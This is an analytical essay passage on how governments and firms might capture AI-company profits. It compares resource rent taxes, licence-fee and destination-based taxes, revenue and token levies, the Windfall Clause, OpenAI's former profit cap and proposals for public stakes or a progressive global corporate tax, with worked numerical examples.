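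The threshold rate, at which deductions grow, would need to be higher for riskier research. Suppose a lab spends 100 on research that either pays off in three years or fails completely, and its investors require 10 percent a year. For the deduction to be worth, on average, what the lab spent, it must grow at 21 percent a year if the chance of success is three in four, and at 75 percent if the chance is one in four. By comparison, Australia's old uplift rate for exploration was about 19 percent in 2014.

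Nobody knows these odds in advance, and companies would have good reason to exaggerate the risk. The odds also change quickly. A lab improving a model that already sells well runs much less risk than it did with its first, and a 75 percent threshold would then exempt nearly all of its profit from the tax. With refunds, the government wouldn't need to estimate the odds, for AI companies or for mines.

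A threshold can also apply to a whole company's accounts. The Parliamentary Budget Office's *Tycoon Super Profits Tax (ECR534)* describes an Australian proposal, not aimed at AI, for a 40 percent tax on profits above a set return on shareholders' equity, equal to the long-term bond rate plus 5 percent. This design would suit AI companies badly. Suppose investors put 100 into a lab, which spends it all on research in the first year. Accounting rules generally treat research as a cost of that year, so the lab's equity falls to about zero, and so does its tax-free allowance, even though the investors have recovered nothing. A resource rent tax would carry the whole 100 forward.

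### Where the comparison with minerals breaks down

A government usually owns the ore before anyone mines it, so a resource rent tax is partly the price of something it sells. No government owns a company's AI model in this way, so advocates of AI taxes point instead to what the public has contributed. Ramzanali cites decades of government research spending. Faivre and Cen describe artists and writers who complain that companies trained models on their work without consent or payment. These are fair reasons for wanting a share of the profits, but they do not establish which country should collect it, because the researchers and writers live all over the world. Pocock and Ryan base their claim on Australian land, water and energy. That is closer to owning a deposit, but it covers only the data centres, and a government could charge more for those inputs instead.

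AI profits are also more likely than mining profits to be quasi-rents, meaning returns that were needed to justify the original investment. Taxing a deposit that a company has already found does not change how much ore it contains. AI companies, however, keep investing in new research in the hope of large profits, so taxing those profits could reduce that research. An AI lab that succeeds where others failed may be in the same position as Boadway and Keen's lucky explorer. We can't tell from its accounts alone how much of its profit was needed to justify the investment.

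Competition may remove the rent before anyone taxes it. Good deposits are in fixed supply, but rivals can train new models, and some release them for anyone to download and run. Wossnig notes that the leading Chinese labs do this with their strongest models. Growiec and colleagues expect the market to stay concentrated, and think AI companies are now charging low prices to grow. I don't have much confidence in either forecast, and this uncertainty is a decent argument for a rent tax, because it collects a lot if the rents last and nothing if competition removes them. A charge on revenue would continue in both cases.

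The last difference is that a model can leave the country. If a company transfers it to a foreign affiliate at too low a price, the state loses more under a tax with refunds. Suppose the state refunds 40 of the 100 spent on the first model above, and the company then makes such a transfer. At an honest price of 149.2, the present value of the model's receipts, the state collects 59.7 and ends up 19.7 ahead, exactly as if the model had stayed. If the company can report a price of 50, the state collects only 20 and ends up 20 behind. At that price, the state would have collected nothing under a resource rent tax, but it would have paid no refund.

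### Profit that leaves as a licence fee

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, point out that multinational technology companies already move intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. Most countries face a simpler version of the problem, because the AI they use was foreign-owned from the start. For example, a British customer contracts with OpenAI's Irish subsidiary or its American parent.

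Wossnig simulated what this could do to a country's tax revenue. The simulation includes 2,000 households, a business sector, a government and the rest of the world. Over 600 periods, robots take over routine work and AI takes over cognitive work. A foreign company owns the AI and charges a markup equal to a quarter of the value added in cognitive work. The markup leaves the country as a licence fee, which local business deducts from its taxable profit. Wossnig compared several taxes, averaging the results over five runs.

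| Policy | Revenue from taxes on capital and AI, % of output | Foreign share of the capital stock at the end, % |
|---|---|---|
| No special tax | 0.0 | 69 |
| 15% tax on robot income | 1.5 | 64 |
| 10% levy on AI value earned in the country | 3.7 | 51 |
| 30% tax on licence fees as they leave, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40 |

The AI rent is about 13 percent of output, and corporate tax collects almost none of it. The foreign owner uses the rent to buy local companies and eventually owns more than two thirds of the country's capital, unless some tax reduces the flow of rent.

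These assumptions largely guarantee the main result. Wossnig made the fee deductible and chose the size of the markup, and competition in the simulation removes the profit on everything else. The taxes ranked the same when Wossnig varied the markup from 10 to 40 percent, but that does not test whether companies will be able to charge and deduct such a fee. The ownership figure depends on the foreign company reinvesting everything locally. If it takes the rent home as goods instead, its share falls to zero, though the country's output also drops. The simulation is best read as a warning about deductible fees, and gives little guidance on how much rent AI will produce.

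The warning applies equally to a resource rent tax. Suppose a local subsidiary sells 100 of AI services, spends 30 in the country and pays its parent a fee of 65. A 40 percent tax on the remaining 5 raises 2. If the fee exceeded 70, the subsidiary would report a loss, which the law would let it carry forward with interest.

The United States differs because it is home to many of the leading AI companies. In Wossnig's version with domestic owners, the rent stays in the country, so the government can tax it through wealth, dividend and capital gains taxes. The risk is that a heavy tax drives companies or their assets abroad.

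### Taxing AI where its customers are

One response is to stop letting companies deduct imported services. The subsidiary's taxable profit then rises from 5 to 70, and the tax from 2 to 28. But the fee may pay for real research. If the subsidiary's fair share of the parent's research costs, with a normal return, is 50, the true rent is only 20, which is less than the tax. If local firms buy directly from abroad rather than through a subsidiary, the extra tax falls on their own returns. Households deduct nothing, so sales to them would need a separate charge.

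A destination-based cash flow tax applies the same idea more consistently. Each country taxes sales to its own residents, ignores exports and gives no deduction for imports. A company can't reduce its tax by moving the model or inflating the licence fee, because the tax depends on where its customers live. The same rule would work very badly for Australian gas, most of which is exported. If every country adopted the tax, companies would deduct research pay where the researchers work and pay tax where the customers live. The United States would bear a large share of the deductions and lose the tax on exports, so it would have little reason to agree.

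Revenue taxes are cruder than a rent tax but much easier to introduce. The Parliamentary Budget Office's *Digital services tax* (2025) estimates that a 3 percent charge on digital revenue earned in Australia above A$20 million would raise about A$3 billion over the budget's forecast period. The charge would cover cloud computing and revenue that companies book overseas. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested a levy of about 3 percent on revenue from AI models. On the subsidiary's sales of 100, such a charge would raise 3. This is more than the 2 raised by the rent tax when the licence fee is deducted, but only 15 percent of a true rent of 20. Like a royalty, the charge would still raise 3 if there were no rent.

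A token tax is charged on each unit of text that a model processes, or on what the customer pays for it. The investor Mark Cuban has proposed a fixed charge per token. Wossnig summarises the commentator Dave Friedman's objections that companies design their own tokens and could make them larger to reduce their tax, and that prices per token have fallen about two-hundredfold a year, so any fixed charge would soon be out of proportion to the price. Irwin and colleagues avoid much of this by charging a percentage of the customer's bill. Cloud companies would check the token counts, and the money would go to the country where people use the AI. This is in effect a sales tax. They would exempt sales to businesses, as Korinek and Lockwood also recommend, to avoid discouraging investment. The exemption makes sense for a tax on consumption, but it would leave much of what AI companies sell untaxed,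 along with any rent they earn on it.

One clear strength of charges based on sales in Wossnig's simulation is that moving most of the computing abroad did not reduce what the levy on AI value raised. Revenue was more sensitive to where the company books its profit. A combination of taxes on the rent raised 5.3 percent of output, down from 7.6 percent, when a foreign owner could shift profit more easily. When Wossnig let the AI company respond to the levy by offering less, output fell by about a fifth, although revenue kept rising with the tax rate up to 40 percent. Wossnig capped the damage in each period, so the simulation can't rule out a rate above which raising the levy would reduce revenue.

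The United States has also treated digital revenue taxes as discrimination against its companies and threatened tariffs in response. Canada has repealed its digital tax, and India has dropped a similar one. Wossnig suggests that countries unwilling to risk retaliation could support freely available models instead, which would reduce the rent flowing abroad and leave nothing to tax.

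## The Windfall Clause and other claims on AI profits

The Windfall Clause is a binding promise by an AI firm, made in advance, to donate a share of any profits above a very high level. Unlike a tax, it doesn't depend on a government with the power and will to impose it, only on the firm's signature. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, thought this would be easier to achieve than tax reform because supporters would have to convince individual firms rather than political majorities.

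The name comes from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He proposed a "common good principle", under which people would develop AI more capable than themselves only for the benefit of all humanity. A firm could still keep its profits up to a ceiling, for example a trillion dollars a year, but would promise to share anything above it with everyone. Bostrom thought this promise would cost almost nothing to make, since any given firm was very unlikely to reach the ceiling.

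Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute liked the idea but did little with it at first, because they were unsure whether directors could legally make such a promise. Cullen O'Keefe, who researched the law there as an intern in 2018, describes this in the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020). O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) then published the full proposal in a longer report, also called *The Windfall Clause*. OpenAI, where O'Keefe had gone to work, was among the report's funders.

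### How much a company would owe

The Clause measures a company's annual worldwide profit, before income tax, as a share of gross world product, the combined output of every country. O'Keefe and colleagues chose a share because a profit that is extraordinary today might be modest in a much larger economy. Their brackets, shown below, are only illustrative. The dollar figures assume a gross world product of $120 trillion, roughly its current level.

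| Annual profit, % of gross world product | In dollars | Share of profit in this bracket that the firm donates |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1–1 | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1–10 | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| 10–100 | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

"The Windfall Clause" reports that only Saudi Aramco then earned enough to reach the second bracket, and reports finding no company in history that had reached the third. The 1 percent rate is about what large American companies already give to charity. Its purpose is to get signatories used to paying and to make it harder for them to argue later that they never meant to be bound.

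### Can directors sign, and would they want to?

Most of the legal analysis concerns Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Directors there may give away company money if the gift is reasonable in size and they reasonably believe it benefits the company. Courts have used the tax code's limit on deductible gifts, 10 percent of taxable income, as a guide to what size is reasonable. Payments under a triggered Clause could be well above that limit. But courts judge a decision by what directors knew when they made it, so O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the relevant figure is the expected cost at signing. They compare the Clause to the stock options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay at the time and later yielded more than $5 billion.

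To estimate that cost, they imagine a firm with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. With those earnings, it would owe $488 billion a year. They put the expected cost, discounted to 2019, at $649 million, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They multiplied by 0.9 for each year, whereas the usual method of dividing by 1.1 for each year gives about $1.1 billion.

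Both figures are small only because the windfall is distant and unlikely. If the same payments had a 10 percent chance of starting in ten years, the expected cost would be about $207 billion. A company with a real prospect of such profits therefore has a weaker legal case for signing and less reason to want to. O'Keefe and colleagues saw this problem and called the project time-sensitive.

"The Windfall Clause: Distributing the Benefits of AI for the Common Good" predicts that a signatory would gain goodwill, attract researchers who care about how their work is used, and face less risk of heavy taxes or expropriation. These benefits would start at once, and the firm might never have to pay. The paper cites a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 percent lower wages, but it is hard to believe that such a remote promise would lower wages nearly as much.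 Its most interesting precedent is Union Minière, a mining company that made huge profits from Congolese uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946 the company offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare, partly for fear of nationalisation. The governor declined it to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits.

### The same profit under the Clause and under a rent tax

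Suppose an AI company spends $200 billion and then takes in $100 billion a year, after running costs, for ten years. Its annual profit never reaches $120 billion, so it owes nothing under the Clause. A resource rent tax with a 10 percent threshold rate and a 40 percent tax rate would collect nothing for two years, $26 billion in the third and $40 billion in each of the remaining seven, for a total of about $306 billion.

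Suppose shareholders have put $20 trillion into a company that earns $2 trillion a year after replacing worn-out equipment. If the normal return is 10 percent, the company earns no rent. The resource rent tax never collects anything, because the unrecovered balance grows by $2 trillion each year and the year's income only offsets that growth. The Clause would take $171 billion a year, cutting the return to about 9.1 percent, so investors who foresaw the payment would not have put up the money. If the company had needed only $2 trillion of capital to earn the same income, the Clause would still take $171 billion a year, while the rent tax would take $800 billion a year once the company had recovered its costs.

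Payments under the Windfall Clause depend on the size of a company's profit, whereas a resource rent tax applies only to profit above what investors needed. The Clause also makes no allowance for earlier losses, so a company that lost money for a decade before its windfall would owe as much as one that had always been profitable. A resource rent tax would let the company deduct those losses with interest. Neither refunds the losses of a company that fails.

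The Clause is simpler to administer, because it uses the accounts of the whole corporate group and needs no ring fence around a model or transfer price for its computing. It covers profits earned in every country, though it binds only the companies that sign. The money would go to independent bodies that spend it for people around the world. O'Keefe and colleagues consider this a major advantage over taxes, which mostly benefit citizens of the country that collects them. They accept that elected governments would have more legitimacy, and would let a well-designed global tax replace the Clause.

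### Enforcement and evasion

A company that owed large sums would be among the most powerful organisations in the world, and might use that power to defeat or intimidate the courts. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing courts with wide reach and giving the recipients shares in the company and access to any AI that would help the company in a lawsuit. They don't claim that these measures would be enough if the rule of law broke down.

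A company could not avoid the Clause by moving profit to a subsidiary, since the Clause counts the whole group's profit. *The Windfall Clause* argues that selling the valuable AI to a firm that hasn't signed would not work either, because the sale price is itself profit. This would capture the profit if the buyer pays full value, but not if the company sells the research early and cheaply, or if its best staff leave to found a rival that never signs.

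A company could also reduce its payment under the brackets by splitting up. If the $2 trillion company became two independent companies with the same shareholders, each earning $1 trillion, the combined payment would fall from $171 billion to about $18 billion. The contract could prevent this by combining the profits of successor companies, but that would be hard to maintain as their owners changed. A resource rent tax has no size threshold, so a company could not avoid it by splitting up.

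Investors might also prefer companies that haven't signed. Larks, a former equity analyst, raised this in the online discussion of *FHI Report*, the post announcing the proposal. In his or her example, an investment returning 20 percent would return only 5 percent after a 25 percent corporate tax and a 50 percent donation. The example is extreme, because the 50 percent rate starts only when profits reach a tenth of world output. But even at the 20 percent rate, an investment returning 15 percent would be left with about 8 percent, less than many investors require. O'Keefe conceded that the Clause would discourage some innovation but thought its benefits probably outweighed this.

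The 2020 report suggests protecting new investors by letting them buy shares that rank ahead of the recipients' claim. Larks replied that new investors would bear the cost unless their shares were exempt, but that with an exemption, a start-up could sign on its first day and then raise so much exempt money that the Clause covered about 1 percent of its shares. O'Keefe said that later advice favoured placing a special class of low-value shares in trust at signing.

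### When rivals would join

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, are more optimistic about firms' incentives. They start from an existing model of a race to build transformative AI. Each firm has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A disaster leaves everyone with nothing. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is the firms' "enmity", meaning how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster. When firms know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses

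s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1,

where Δ is its lead over the second firm. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. It accepts a 60 percent chance of disaster because its rival would overtake it if it were any more careful.

A Windfall Clause makes losing less painful because part of the prize goes to causes that the losers also value. Suppose each firm considers giving away the whole prize 40 percent as bad as a disaster. If the winner must donate 71 percent of the prize, effective enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the leader can be completely safe. The leader's expected payoff, including the value it places on the donations, rises from 0.4 to 0.71. Bova and colleagues find that firms gain from joining under a wider range of conditions when the race is more dangerous, for instance because there are more competitors. Firms also rarely want to leave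 once they learn who is ahead.

This supports the 2020 brackets less than it seems to. Under those brackets, a firm earning 2 percent of gross world product donates only about a tenth of its profit, and in the example above, a pledge of a tenth raises safety from just 0.40 to 0.43. The model's Clause also takes effect only if every competitor signs. The result about leaving applies during the race, when the Clause still protects the leader from disaster. Once a firm has won, paying is only a cost. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might then be able to disrupt legal proceedings, but they assume in the model that it pays.

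No AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause.

### OpenAI's cap on returns

OpenAI came closest to making a similar promise. In March 2019, it announced a "capped-profit" company controlled by its original nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). The company capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. It negotiated the cap with each investor and expected lower multiples in later rounds. Any returns above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

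This is closer to a resource rent tax than the Clause is, because the trigger depends on how much investors put in. But a fixed multiple doesn't account for how long they wait. A hundredfold return is 58 percent a year if it takes ten years and 26 percent if it takes twenty. The nonprofit's share was 100 percent above the cap, so investors had no financial reason to want the company to earn more. Press reports in 2023, collected in the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, said the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. That would have worked much like a 20 percent threshold rate, and the nonprofit might have had to wait a very long time for its money.

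OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, while it was still making losses. In a letter quoted in Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that the capped structure made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate advanced AI. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all owners now hold ordinary shares, and the nonprofit has 26 percent, worth about $130 billion at the time. The nonprofit also receives extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, a threshold equivalent to growth of about 17 percent a year.

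The nonprofit therefore gets more from a moderate success than it would have under the cap, but probably less from an enormous one, which is the case the Windfall Clause was written for. Removing the cap is a discouraging precedent for promises made in advance, but an imperfect one, because the nonprofit was both the beneficiary and in control of the company, while the Clause would give outside recipients a contract they could enforce.

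### A public stake without a public contribution

Senator Bernie Sanders's 2026 bill would give the public a 50 percent stake in leading AI companies. The stake resembles a Brown tax, except that the government would not share the costs.

The good mining project from the earlier example costs 100 and has receipts worth 149.2 today. Under a 50 percent Brown tax, investors pay 50 and keep receipts worth 74.6, so they gain 24.6. If the public instead takes half the shares for nothing, investors pay the full 100 and keep the same 74.6. They would lose 25.4, so they would not start the project, even though it would create 49.2 of value.

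Taking half of an existing company would not undo any past investment, and it might not deter the company's next projects either. If the company pays for them out of profits, half of those profits belong to the public, which then shares the cost much as it would under a Brown tax. But if the company raised new money from outside and the government kept its 50 percent without contributing, the new investors would pay for everything and receive only part of the return. Founders of the next AI company would also expect to lose half of it if they succeeded.

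### A progressive tax on global profits

The Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes that governments tax companies at higher rates as their profits grow. A company earning $100 billion might pay 30 percent or more, while a small business might pay 20 percent. Unlike the Windfall Clause, the tax would be compulsory, and it would apply to companies long before their profits approached 1 percent of world output.

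The Trust would build on an international tax agreement negotiated through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. One part of the agreement sets a minimum tax rate of 15 percent for large multinationals. The Trust would eventually raise this rate, perhaps to 25 percent, which the proposal estimates would bring in at least $400 billion more a year. The other part lets countries tax a quarter of a company's "residual" profit, meaning profit above 10 percent of revenue, divided according to where its customers are. The Trust would raise that share to as much as half. If a company earned $100 billion on revenue of $400 billion, its residual profit would be $60 billion. A country with a tenth of its sales could tax $1.5 billion of that profit now and $3 billion under the Trust's maximum share.

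Neither measure identifies the economic rents that the Trust says its proposal would capture. A company earning $100 billion on $1 trillion of capital would pay a higher rate than one earning $5 billion on $10 billion, even though the first earns a 10 percent return and the second earns 50 percent. Measuring profit against revenue has a similar flaw, because a business with expensive data centres needs a high margin just to give its investors a normal return. The Trust concedes that companies would have a strong incentive to split up, as they would under the Clause.

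More than 140 countries have committed to the OECD agreement, but American objections have stalled the part that would tax profits based on where customers are. The minimum tax will not apply to American multinationals. The Trust presents its plan as a long-term strategy that would need a change in American politics.
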